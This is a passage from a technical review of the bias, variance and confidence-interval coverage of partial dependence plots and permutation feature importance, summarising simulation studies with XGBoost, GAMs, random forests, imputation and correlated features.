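The features of $f_1$ are standard normal, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. The other two functions have independent features. $f_2$ is a standard test function by Friedman, and $f_3$ gives the combined amplitude of two overlapping waves with amplitudes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and phases $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Each dataset also contains two irrelevant features, and the noise's standard deviation is a fifth of the outcome's.

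The two learners were XGBoost and a generalised additive model (GAM) made of smooth curves and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. Each had one version tuned for accuracy and another with settings picked by hand to overfit. Heiß and colleagues fixed the settings beforehand for each function and sample size, so their variances leave out the variation that tuning adds. They also tuned using 10,000 extra held-out rows, which few researchers have.

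For every combination they drew 30 datasets of 1,250 rows and 30 of 10,000, and computed PD in three ways:

- train on all rows and average over the same rows
- train on 80% of the rows and average over the held-out 20%
- use five-fold cross-validation, which computes a curve for each of five models on the fifth of the rows it did not train on, and then averages the five curves

They centred all curves and compared them with the partial dependence (PD) of $f$ at the same grid points. To separate the two kinds of variance, they kept each trained model fixed and recomputed its PD on 30 new datasets. The spread of those curves is the Monte Carlo variance, and subtracting it from the total variance leaves the learner variance. They did this for XGBoost with 1,250 rows.

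### Bias in the PD curves

The table shows the error in the PD of $X_1$ for $f_1$, the function with correlated features, computed on held-out rows. All values are averages over the grid, and the variance includes Monte Carlo variance. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding and because the variance estimate divides by 29 instead of 30.

| Learner | Rows | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
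|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, tuned | 1,250 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| GAM, overfitting | 1,250 | 0.000 | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,250 | 0.289 | 0.012 | 0.301 |
| XGBoost, overfitting | 1,250 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.188 |
| GAM, tuned | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| GAM, overfitting | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.229 | 0.225 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 10,000 | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.180 |
| XGBoost, overfitting | 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.103 |

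For tuned XGBoost, bias makes up at least 96% of the error at both sample sizes. The true centred curve is a straight line with slope 1 and a root mean square of about 1, so a typical bias of 0.54 with 1,250 rows is about half the size of the effect. Refitting the model would produce curves that are close to each other but centred on the wrong line. With the independent features of $f_2$, the bias for $X_1$ is only 0.12, although that curve varies about twice as much, and the bias falls to about 0.03 with 10,000 rows.

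The overfitting version of XGBoost gives a better curve for $X_1$ than the tuned version at both sample sizes, even though it predicts worse. For $X_2$ the tuned version is better, with an error of 0.167 at 1,250 rows compared with 0.389 for the overfitting version. Tuning optimizes accuracy on real rows, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are nearly equal, but PD also averages predictions over artificial rows where they are far apart.

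The overfitting GAM got worse with more data, but Heiß and colleagues chose new overfitting settings for each sample size, so one should not expect more data to have this effect in general.

### Training rows or held-out rows for PD

Computing PD on training rows can add bias, but the added bias was negligible, even for overfitting models. For tuned XGBoost with 10,000 rows, the bias for $X_1$ was 0.414 on training rows, 0.420 on held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. The bias was slightly lower on training rows possibly because that model was trained on all the rows instead of 80% of them.

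A likely reason is that the PD formula contains no outcomes. An overfitting model fits the noise in its training outcomes, but that noise is positive as often as negative, so it makes the curve rougher without shifting it consistently up or down. PD also sets the feature to $x$ in every row, which moves most rows away from the points where the model fitted their noise.

Holding out rows leaves fewer rows for training and far fewer for averaging. For the tuned GAM on $f_1$ with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error for $X_1$ was 0.0051 on training rows, 0.0089 on held-out rows and 0.0053 with cross-validation. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training rows are safe for PD in practice and often preferable. There is no proof of this for learners in general, and their datasets had at most seven features. With hundreds of features, a model has many more ways to adapt to individual rows.

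### Learner variance and Monte Carlo variance

The next table splits the variance of the PD of $X_1$ for $f_2$, with XGBoost and 1,250 rows.

| Version | Rows used for PD | Learner variance | Monte Carlo variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | training | 0.083 | 0.0029 |
| Overfitting | held-out | 0.097 | 0.0146 |
| Overfitting | cross-validation | 0.043 | 0.0028 |
| Tuned | training | 0.021 | 0.0008 |
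| Tuned | held-out | 0.024 | 0.0039 |
| Tuned | cross-validation | 0.018 | 0.0008 |

Learner variance is much larger than Monte Carlo variance in every case. The Monte Carlo variance is five times as large on the 250 held-out rows as on 1,250 rows, which matches the $1/n$ formula.

Compared with using training rows, cross-validation reduces the learner variance by 48% for the overfitting version but by only 13% for the tuned version. Averaging five curves multiplies the variance of a single curve by $\rho + (1-\rho)/5$, as in the earlier formula for ensembles, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two models' curves. The held-out strategy trains on 80% of the rows, as each cross-validation model does, so we can use its variance as the variance of a single curve. The table then implies a correlation of about 0.3 for the overfitting models and 0.7 for the tuned ones.

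In a separate experiment, Heiß and colleagues computed PD from $f$ itself instead of a fitted model, using between 10 and a million rows. In $f_2$, the error for $X_1$, which interacts with $X_2$, fell roughly as $1/n$, while the error for $X_4$, which has no interactions, was negligible at every sample size.

This distinction is less clear in fitted models. On held-out rows, the overfitting XGBoost models had a Monte Carlo variance of 0.0150 for $X_4$, as much as for $X_1$, so they must have learned interactions that $f_2$ does not contain. The tuned models' variance for $X_4$ was only 0.0006. For $X_1$, the variance calculated by integration from $f_2$ itself is about 0.0071 with 250 rows. The overfitting models have twice that variance and the tuned models about half, which suggests that tuning also suppressed part of the real interaction.

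The study also covers accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which average the change in prediction across each narrow interval of the feature and add up the averages. Each average uses only the rows in its interval, which is two or three rows when 250 held-out rows are split into about 100 intervals. For tuned XGBoost and $X_1$ in $f_2$, the Monte Carlo variance of ALE on held-out rows was 0.074, compared with 0.004 for PD.

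These variances are estimated from only 30 repetitions, so at one grid point each has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, and small differences between strategies mean little. The results also cover only two kinds of learner, GAMs and XGBoost. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, plotted the PD of three others for the function $x_1^2 + x_2 - 5x_1x_2$. A linear regression gave straight lines even where the true curve bends. A random forest had a much higher error on the test data than on the training data, where its error was low, and its curves were noisy, especially near the ends of each feature's range. A support vector machine (a learner that can fit smooth nonlinear functions) had low training and test errors and came closest to the true curves.

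### A good PD curve with a poor PFI

The wave function $f_3$ shows that the error in PD can be a poor guide to the error in PFI. The phase $\theta_1$ affects $f_3$ only through its difference from $\theta_2$, which is equally likely to be any angle, so the true PD of $\theta_1$ is flat, like that of $X_2$ in the worked example. With 1,250 rows, tuned XGBoost estimates this PD with a typical error of 0.11, which is small compared with the standard deviation of $f_3$, about 3.

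The Monte Carlo variance suggests that the models nevertheless miss most of the effect. For $f_3$, the centred curves of individual rows have a variance of about 1.05 around the flat PD, which gives a Monte Carlo variance of $1.05/250 = 0.0042$ on held-out rows. The models' Monte Carlo variance is only 0.0007, so their individual curves have a variance of about 0.175, a sixth of that for $f_3$.

Heiß and colleagues did not compute PFI, but these numbers limit what it can be. The true PFI of $\theta_1$ is $2 \cdot 1.05 = 2.1$. By the covariance formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average PFI of the models is at most

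$$2\sqrt{1.05 \cdot 0.175} \approx 0.86,$$

less than half the true value.

### Why PFI needs held-out rows

PFI compares predictions with outcomes, and on training rows the model was fitted to those same outcomes. The size of this problem is easy to calculate for a one-nearest-neighbour model, which predicts for any row the outcome of the training row with the closest feature value. Suppose the only feature is continuous and irrelevant, and the outcomes are pure noise with variance $s^2$.

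On the training data, every row is its own nearest neighbour, so the loss is zero. After shuffling, a row receives another row's prediction, and the squared difference between two independent outcomes averages $2s^2$, so the PFI is about $2s^2$. On held-out data, the prediction is the outcome of an unrelated row both before and after shuffling. The loss is about $2s^2$ each time, so the PFI is about 0, which is the true value.

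Using held-out rows does not change this model's PD plot. The model has no other features to average over, so the plot is the model itself, a jagged line with variance $s^2$ around the true flat line.

Less extreme learners have the same problem to a smaller degree. With a single feature, shuffling only rearranges the predictions, so their squares cancel, and PFI is twice the sample covariance between outcomes and predictions. On training rows, each outcome helps determine its own prediction. If a model averages the $k$ nearest rows, each outcome has a weight of $1/k$ in its own prediction, so the PFI of the irrelevant feature is about $2s^2/k$.

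Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2022), in *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning*, tested how the number of irrelevant features affects PFI. They generated 100 rows from $Y = X_1 + 2X_1^2 + 2X_2$ plus noise with variance 25, added between 1 and 40 irrelevant features, and repeated this 500 times for each number. When they fitted linear regressions and computed PFI on the same rows, the irrelevant features appeared important, and increasingly so as their number grew. The least-squares result from the section on bias gives an average false importance of about 0.5 with one irrelevant feature and 0.9 with 40. When they trained on two thirds of the rows and computed PFI on the rest, the importance of the irrelevant features stayed close to zero.

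Computing PFI on held-out rows did not correct the error from a wrong model. A regression without the squared term missed most of the importance of $X_1$. The covariance formula gives an average PFI of 2 for this regression, while the true value is 18.

More flexible learners behave similarly. Molnar, König and colleagues trained XGBoost with default settings on 20 irrelevant features. PFI on test data correctly indicated that all of them were irrelevant, although the model used many of them in its predictions.

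### The case for training rows

Advice on whether to compute permutation feature importance (PFI) on training or test data has changed. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) allows either training or test loss for general learners. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* at first left the question open. An early version of its chapter *Feature Importance* described a support vector machine trained on 200 rows with 50 random features and a random outcome. The model's mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on test data. A later edition advises readers to use unseen data for PFI.

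The main argument for computing permutation importance on training rows is that it shows which features the model has learned to use, whether or not they help on new data. Dankers recommends training rows for this purpose in *PFI*, a chapter of a seminar book on interpretable machine learning. But a measure that doesn't use outcomes shows this more directly. In the nearest-neighbour example, the mean squared change in the predictions after shuffling is about $2s^2$ on both training and held-out rows, which shows that the model relies on the feature without suggesting that the feature predicts the outcome.

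Comparing PFI on training and held-out data can still be useful because, according to scikit-learn's user guide, features that matter only on the training set may be causing the model to overfit. Dankers made this comparison using gradient boosting on four independent features with different effects, and reported PFI as a ratio of losses. For a tuned model, the ratios reached 2.4 on test data and 4 on training data. An overfitting model had nearly the same test ratios but much higher training ratios. For an underfitting model, the ratios reached only about 1.6 on test data and 1.8 on training data.

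Dankers also used a dataset on 1,470 employees to predict who would leave. With an overfitting model, distance from home was the most important feature on test data but fourth on training data. With an underfitting model, work-life balance ranked last on test data but first on training data. The underfitting model's importance ratios were all between 0.9 and 1.2, where 1 means no importance, and Dankers reports no error bars, so much of the reordering could be due to chance.

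### Measured bias in PFI on held-out rows

Khan and colleagues also measured the bias of held-out PFI in a larger simulation, with 200 repetitions and 45 irrelevant features. The table shows three of the relevant features. $X_5$ has a linear effect. $X_1$ has a slope of 2 or $-2$, depending on a coin flip $C_1$ that is also in the data. $U_1$ acts only through the term $2\sin(\pi U_1U_2)$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are uniform between $-1$ and 1. The true PD curves of $X_1$ and $U_1$ are flat because their effects average to zero. The GAM in this study had no interaction terms.

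| Feature | True PFI | Learner | Bias, 500 rows | Bias, 5,000 rows | Bias, 50,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_5$ | 8.0 | XGBoost | −13% | +1% | +3% |
| $X_5$ | 8.0 | additive GAM | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| $X_1$ | 8.0 | XGBoost | −88% | −83% | −77% |
| $X_1$ | 8.0 | additive GAM | −56% | −57% | −57% |
| $U_1$ | 3.1 | XGBoost | −93% | −57% | −20% |
| $U_1$ | 3.1 | additive GAM | −100% | −100% | −100% |

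The additive model recovers the linear effect almost perfectly but misses $U_1$ completely at every sample size, as the covariance formula implies. XGBoost can learn the interaction between $U_1$ and $U_2$, but even with 50,000 rows it misses a fifth of the importance.

The PFI of $X_1$ is even harder to estimate. In the setup used by Khan and colleagues, five other features together determine 93% of the variance of $X_1$, although the paper describes its correlations with other features as small. Because of this dependence, a shuffled value of $X_1$ rarely fits the rest of its row. With 50,000 rows, XGBoost's loss on real rows was only 0.46 above the noise variance of 1, but the PFI of $X_1$ was 6.2 too low. As with the PD curves for $f_1$, good predictions on real rows did not guarantee a good estimate.

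Khan and colleagues recomputed PFI on a dataset of 100,000 rows to check whether small validation sets had caused the bias. The bias remained, so it came from the trained models. Khan and colleagues show the spread of the estimates only as box plots and do not divide it into learner variance and Monte Carlo variance. No study seems to have measured all three parts of the error for PFI, as Heiß and colleagues did for PD.

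## Simulations that test the confidence intervals

In a simulation, a researcher can repeat the whole study thousands of times and count how often the interval contains its target. Molnar and colleagues did this for intervals built by refitting the model. Nadeau and Bengio's correction greatly improved their coverage, but in most settings a nominal 95% interval still contained its target less than 95% of the time.

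### The coverage study

They simulated a linear and a non-linear process,

$$Y = X_1 - X_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad Y = X_1 - \sqrt{1 - X_2} + X_3X_4 + (X_4/10)^2 + \varepsilon,$$

with independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, and a noise variance of 1. The noise is strong here, since the features explain only about 14% of the outcome's variance in the linear process and 16% in the non-linear one.

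In each repetition, they drew a dataset of 100 or 1,000 rows, trained a linear regression, a decision tree or a random forest 15 times on resampled rows, and computed the intervals with and without the correction. They ran 10,000 repetitions per setting, so chance affects the coverage figures by at most about half a percentage point. The table gives the results for 1,000 rows, with the bootstrap first and subsampling second. Each figure is an average over the features and, for PD, also over five grid points from 0.1 to 0.9.

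| Process and learner | PD, uncorrected | PD, corrected | PFI, uncorrected | PFI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, regression | 41% / 33% | 89% / 80% | 25% / 21% | 68% / 60% |
| Linear, forest | 38% / 35% | 87% / 83% | 42% / 38% | 90% / 86% |
| Linear, tree | 57% / 48% | 96% / 91% | 42% / 34% | 90% / 81% |
| Non-linear, regression | 41% / 33% | 89% / 81% | 25% / 21% | 67% / 59% |
| Non-linear, forest | 38% / 36% | 86% / 83% | 41% / 38% | 89% / 86% |
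| Non-linear, tree | 59% / 51% | 97% / 94% | 58% / 46% | 97% / 92% |

Across both sample sizes, the uncorrected intervals covered their targets 33–59% of the time for PD and 21–68% for PFI. With the correction, coverage rose to 80–98% for PD and 59–99% for PFI. These figures are the same in the 2021 preprint by Molnar and colleagues and the version published in 2023.

When each refit used fresh data, the standard formula's intervals had 94–95% coverage in every setting. The shortfall in the table therefore comes from refits sharing rows, not from the t-distribution or the number of refits.

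Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 rows left the coverage for PD almost unchanged and lowered it for PFI, in one case from 72% to 59%. More rows make the estimates more accurate but also narrow the intervals, while the correlation between refits stays about the same.

### Why the importance of linear models did worst

A large-sample calculation for the linear process explains the lowest figures. Write $x$ for the feature minus its mean, $\beta$ for its true coefficient and $\sigma^2$ for its variance. The error in the PFI from one refit is then approximately

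$$\underbrace{2\beta\,\overline{\varepsilon x}}_{\text{training rows}} + \underbrace{2\beta\,\overline{\varepsilon x} + 2\beta^2\big(\overline{x^2} - \sigma^2\big)}_{\text{test rows}},$$

where each bar is an average over the rows named below it. As described earlier, noise that happens to rise with the feature inflates both the fitted coefficient and the importance measured on the test rows.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/12$, the variance of $2\beta\varepsilon x$ is 0.333 and that of $2x^2$ is only 0.022, so nearly all the error comes from $2\beta\varepsilon x$. This term appears on both sides of the split, so the refits all have much the same error. If each refit averages over all shuffles, the correlation between their errors is 0.91, whereas the correction assumes 0.37.

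Using only a few random shuffles adds noise that the refits do not share. If we assume five shuffles per refit, the correlation falls to 0.80. The predicted coverage of the subsampling intervals is then 21% without the correction and 59% with it, compared with 21% and 60% in the simulation. The corrected interval would have to be about 2.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

The partial dependence of a linear model depends on the noise in the training rows but not on the outcomes in the test rows, so the refits have a lower correlation, about 0.61. The predicted coverage is 33% and 80%, which matches the measured coverage exactly.

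These results depend on how noisy the data are. In the worked example from the earlier sections, $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$, the variance of $f$ is 13 times the noise variance. With subsampling, the same calculation shows that corrected PFI intervals cover the true value about 91% of the time for $X_1$ and 94% for $X_2$. The correction therefore works worst when the signal is weak, which is when researchers most need a reliable interval.

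Trees did better because their refits vary more. In the non-linear process, the corrected bootstrap intervals for the PD of trees even reached 97–98% coverage.

### Why coverage fell as refits were added

The same calculation shows how quickly coverage falls with more refits. The next table gives the results for the PD of the linear model with subsampling.

| Refits | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
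| 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 60% | 86% |
| 15 | 33% | 80% |
| 30 | 23% | 79% |

With two refits, the intervals cover well only because they are very wide. The t-distribution then has one degree of freedom and a 97.5% quantile of 12.7, compared with 2.14 for 15 refits. As the number of refits grows, coverage falls towards 0% for the uncorrected interval and levels off at about 77% for the corrected one.

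Some software reports quantiles of the results from single refits instead. In an example by Burk and colleagues, the range between these quantiles was wider than the uncorrected intervals and narrower than the corrected ones. This range shows how much single refits differ, not how uncertain their average is.

### Covering the learner's average while missing the truth

All these coverage figures are for the learner-PD and learner-PFI, as Molnar and colleagues state in a footnote. Intervals can therefore cover the learner's average 95% of the time and almost never contain the true value.

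Their own study includes such a case. In the non-linear process, the true PD of $X_2$ is $-\sqrt{1-x}$ plus a constant, a curve that becomes steeper towards $x = 1$. A linear regression can only produce a straight line, with an average slope of 0.8. With fresh data for each refit, the intervals for this learner had 95% coverage because their target was the average line.

At $x = 0.5$, the average line is 0.04 above the true curve. With 1,000 rows, an interval that covers the average line 95% of the time would contain the true value about 78% of the time. At $x = 1$, the average line is 0.27 below the true curve and the interval extends 0.13 to each side, so it would contain the true value less than 2% of the time.

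More data makes this problem worse if the bias stays the same. In the worked example, least squares with all predictions multiplied by 0.8 has an average PFI of 6.4 for $X_1$ instead of the true 8. An interval of the right width for the learner-PFI would contain the learner-PFI 95% of the time at each sample size, but it would contain the true value about 70% of the time with 100 rows, 19% with 400 and less than 1% with 1,000.

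The bias usually shrinks as the sample grows, but if the confidence interval shrinks faster, it covers the truth less often. This happened with tuned XGBoost in the simulations by Heiß and colleagues. For the PD of $X_1$ with correlated features, the typical bias was 4.9 times the standard deviation of the estimate with 1,250 rows and 6.6 times with 10,000.

### Intervals from a model's own variance formula

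Linear regressions and Gaussian processes (learners that attach an uncertainty to each prediction) have variance formulas that can be used to calculate a confidence band for PD without refits. Molnar and colleagues compared this approach with 15 corrected refits. The outcome was $4X_1 - 2X_2 + 2X_3 - X_4 + X_5$ plus noise, again with independent uniform features. This time the noise was weak, with a standard deviation one fifth of the signal's. They calculated the true PD analytically and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

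| Learner | Rows | Coverage, own formula | Coverage, refits | Width, own formula | Width, refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 200 | 34% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression | 1,000 | 35% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian process | 200 | 66% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian process | 1,000 | 71% | 97% | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The linear regression had low coverage because its formula accounts for errors in the coefficients but not for the Monte Carlo error from averaging over a limited number of test rows. Bias does not explain the low coverage, since the model was correctly specified. With 200 rows, the coefficients contribute a standard error of about 0.04 to the PD, and the choice of test rows contributes about 0.15. A band based only on the coefficient error should cover about 35% of the time, which agrees with the simulation.

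With 1,000 rows, the Gaussian process had wider bands on average than the refits, but its bands contained the true value less often. Their widths had a standard deviation of 0.31, larger than their mean, so some very wide bands probably raised the average while many others were too narrow.

The missing error affects only the height of the linear model's curve. The regression's traditional standard error is correct for the slope, whereas the corrected subsampling interval from the refits would cover the true slope only about 78% of the time. The traditional standard error is therefore the better choice for the shape of a correctly specified regression's PD plot. The refits did so well in this comparison because most of the error in the uncentred curve came from the test rows, as the correction assumes.

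### Missing values as a further source of error

The studies described so far used complete data. Researchers often fill in missing values before training (imputation) and then treat the filled-in values as real. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) tested how this affects the corrected intervals.

They used the same two formulas with 1,000 rows of normally distributed features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5. They removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, either completely at random or depending on the other features or on the removed values themselves. They then filled the gaps in four ways, trained XGBoost and linear regressions on resampled rows, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The confidence intervals were meant to cover the learner's expected PD or PFI without missing values.

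Two of the four methods use single imputation, which produces one completed dataset. Mean imputation replaces every missing value with the feature's average, and MissForest predicts it with random forests. The other two are versions of MICE, a multiple imputation method that predicts each incomplete feature from the others and adds random variation. It produces $M$ completed datasets, and the analysis runs on each. Rubin's rules then combine the results into a total variance,

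$$T = \overline{W} + \Big(1 + \frac{1}{M}\Big)B,$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the average variance within the datasets (here the corrected variance from the refits) and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between them. Single imputation provides no estimate of $B$, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty about the missing values.

With 40% of the values missing, single imputation gave poor coverage, and mean imputation was especially bad for PFI. Multiple imputation usually came close to the coverage with complete data and sometimes exceeded it. The version of MICE that fills gaps with observed values from similar rows worked best for the linear process, and the version based on random forests worked best for the non-linear one. When missingness depended on the missing values themselves, all methods did considerably worse for the PD of linear models.

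Mean imputation biased PFI strongly but PD very little, as a linear model with independent features illustrates. If 40% of one feature's values are removed at random and replaced with the mean, the feature's variance and its covariance with the outcome both fall by 40%. The fitted coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance, so the coefficient and the slope of the PD line stay correct on average. PFI is twice the coefficient times the covariance, so it falls by 40%. The intervals for PFI became narrower as more values went missing, although the data contained less information.

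MissForest instead overstated importance. Golchian and Wright suggest that it overfitted to the important features because the imputation also used the outcome. If so, the imputed values in the test rows contained information about the same outcomes used to calculate PFI.

The good coverage of multiple imputation was partly luck. Golchian and Wright explain that MICE overestimated the variance while the bootstrap underestimated it, and they warn that these errors may not cancel in other data. The results for the linear process are easier to interpret, because the non-linear formula contains $\sqrt{1-X_2}$, which has no real value when $X_2$ exceeds 1. For a standard normal feature, that happens in about 16% of rows. Multiple imputation also requires more computation, since one analysis with 40 completed datasets and 15 refits for each takes 600 training runs.

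### How the correction performs in other uses

Researchers have also tested the correction on quantities other than PD and PFI. This evidence is indirect, but the problem of overlapping training and test sets is the same.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared six kinds of confidence interval for AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, using five-fold cross-validation on 1,761 of 2,047 datasets. Nominal 95% intervals with the correction contained the target about 76% of the time. Uncorrected standard intervals contained it 57–61% of the time, or 72–75% with a t-quantile. The best method used the standard deviation between folds without dividing by the square root of the number of folds, and its coverage was about 87%.

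The 76% coverage probably understates how well the correction works. Roth used half of each dataset for cross-validation and the other half to estimate the true AUC. Both estimates have about the same sampling error, so even an exact 95% interval would contain the second estimate only about 83% of the time. The correction should also make a five-fold interval 1.5 times as wide, yet its coverage was hardly higher than the t-interval's. This suggests that the corrected interval did not use the larger t-quantile that Molnar and colleagues use. With that quantile, it would have been almost as wide as the best method's interval.

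*Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (He and Yan, 2026) shows that, in randomised experiments, a corrected test can find differences too rarely or too often. He and Yan studied a test of whether a model can identify the people who benefit most from a treatment. The test ranks the people in each fold with a model trained on the other folds. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, a test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of experiments. With a single feature, the corrected test did so in 4.4% of simulations with two folds, 3.7% with five, 5.3% with ten, 9.3% with 20 and 12.1% with 50.

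This happens because the correction assumes a correlation that falls as $1/K$ for $K$ folds, but the actual correlation in this test falls only as $1/\sqrt{K}$. With many features, the correction overstates the variance for any number of folds above two. He and Yan also prove that with one feature the test statistic is not normally distributed, so even the exact variance would not give the right error rate.

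The PFI of an irrelevant feature has a similarly unusual distribution. In a linear model with independent features, it is proportional to the chance covariance with the noise in the training rows times that in the test rows. Averaged over many subsampled refits and all shuffles, it is approximately

$$\frac{2s^2}{n}\,(Z^2 - 1),$$

where $s^2$ is the noise variance and $Z$ is a standard normal variable that depends on the dataset. The average is slightly negative in 68% of datasets and can be clearly positive in the others. With a 63.2/36.8 split, the corrected interval contains zero in about 94% of datasets, which is close to the nominal level. In the remaining 6%, the whole interval lies above zero and the feature appears relevant. A symmetric 95% interval should make that mistake only 2.5% of the time.

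### Nested cross-validation and its cost

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, criticise variance estimates like Nadeau and Bengio's for not addressing the covariance between folds, which is the source of the problem. In their example, with 90 rows and 1,000 features, ordinary 90% intervals for prediction error missed the target 31% of the time instead of 10%. They propose nested cross-validation, which estimates the error of cross-validation from the data:

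1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the remaining folds.
2. Train a model on all the remaining folds and measure its loss on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results, and subtract the estimated variance that comes from testing on only one fold.
4. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average.

The resulting intervals came close to the intended coverage in many of their examples. But the procedure takes $LK(K+1)/2$ training runs for $K$ folds and $L$ random divisions (Cao and Stringer, 2026, *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*). With five folds and the suggested 200 divisions, that is 3,000 runs, 200 times as many as 15 refits take. If each run also includes the tuning described earlier, it becomes 251 runs, and the total rises to 753,000.

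Cao and Stringer derive a formula that gives the same interval from a single fit. It works for squared error and for penalised regressions whose predictions are linear in the outcomes, such as ridge regression and smoothing splines. It does not work for random forests or boosted trees.

Nested cross-validation would also need changes before it could replace the correction for PD. It measures how far the cross-validation estimate is from the performance of the model trained on the data at hand. For PD, the corresponding target is the model-PD, not the learner-PD. In an additive linear model, the average slope over the folds is almost the same as the slope of the model trained on all the data, and the slope has no Monte Carlo error. The estimated uncertainty about the slope would therefore be close to zero, even if another dataset would have given a very different slope.

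## Experiments with correlated features

Most of the coverage results so far come from data with independent features. When features are strongly correlated, marginal PD and PFI rely on extrapolation: the model must make predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur and for which it had little or no training data.

### How shuffling leaves the data

If two standard normal features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the real rows. Shuffling $X_1$ raises this to 1.41, so about a third of the shuffled rows lie further from the line $x_1 = x_2$ than 99.7% of the real rows do.

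PD has the same problem, especially near the ends of the curve. At $x = 2$, the PD of $X_1$ averages predictions over all values of $X_2$, but about 95% of real rows with $X_1 = 2$ have an $X_2$ between 0.9 and 2.7. Only 17% of the values in the average are in this range. At $x = 0$, in the middle of the curve, the corresponding share is 62%.

A model can be wrong about the rare combinations and still predict well. Suppose the true function is $f(x) = x_1$, so $X_2$ is irrelevant, and the noise variance is 1. A model that predicts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has an expected loss of 1.05 on real rows, compared with 1.00 for $f$, a difference that is easy to miss. But its PFI is 0.55 for $X_1$ and 0.45 for $X_2$, instead of the true values of 2 and 0. Its PD curves both have slope 0.5, instead of the true slopes of 1 and 0.

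The proofs about bias showed that, with correlated features, PFI is too high on average even for an unbiased learner. A learner that tends to split an effect between correlated features adds a bias that more refits cannot remove.

A model's predictions away from the training data depend on the learner. Linear regression extends the same plane in every direction. A tree can only predict averages of training outcomes, while a neural network can predict almost any value.

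### The original experiments

Several studies of random forests had found that permutation feature importance (PFI) overrates correlated features before Hooker and Mentch proposed extrapolation as the explanation in 2019. (Later papers usually cite the version they published with Zhou in 2021.) One of Hooker and Mentch's examples is a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women, so PFI depends on the model's predictions for pregnant men.

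They simulated ten features, uniform between 0 and 1, with the outcome

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \varepsilon$$

and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Only $X_1$ and $X_2$ were correlated, at either 0 or 0.9. (They used a Gaussian copula, which draws correlated normal values and converts them to uniform ones.) On 2,000 rows they trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. They then computed PFI on the training rows, ranked the features, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

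The true marginal PFI of each feature depends only on its coefficient, so $X_1$ to $X_5$ should be tied at any correlation. With independent features, all three learners gave the right order, including the tie. At a correlation of 0.9, only the linear regression did. The forests and the neural networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$ to $X_5$, and often above $X_9$. A small error is enough to change the ranks of tied features, but it takes a large one to rank $X_1$ above $X_9$, whose true importance is 1.44 times as high.

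In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, so that both should tie with $X_8$ and rank below $X_3$ to $X_5$. They tried seven correlations between 0 and 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation pushed $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$ to $X_5$, and this effect was strongest in the forest's built-in importance. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With strong correlation, the average rank of $X_1$ and $X_2$ never fell below 5, while the correct value is 4.

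A simpler simulation shows how the errors arise. The outcome was $X_1$ plus a little noise, and $X_2$ had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. Hooker and Mentch trained forests and neural networks on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times.

A tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. Hardly any rows combine a high $X_1$ with a low $X_2$, so the box that covers this corner extends to one of the two ends of the data, where both features are high or both are low. Some trees average rows from one end and some from the other, so the forest's prediction lies in between. Away from the data, the forest's predictions therefore change with $X_2$ even though the outcome does not depend on it, much like the predictions of the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$.

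The main problem with the neural networks was variance. Different networks made similar predictions near the data, but their predictions diverged increasingly away from it. Averaging over refits on fresh data can therefore remove much of the error from a network's PD curve, but not from a forest's. Averaging doesn't help PFI in the same way, because squared error turns differences between the models' predictions into an upward bias.

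Correlation had less clear effects on PD than on PFI. In the ten-feature simulation, the forests' PD curves flattened near the ends of each feature's range. The curve for $X_1$ flattened less when $X_1$ was correlated with $X_2$, so it could look steeper than the curves for $X_3$ to $X_5$, even though all four features have the same coefficient. The networks' PD curves varied more between datasets when the features were correlated. In the simpler simulation, the individual conditional expectation curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could depart from it widely elsewhere.

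### A re-run with restricted permutations

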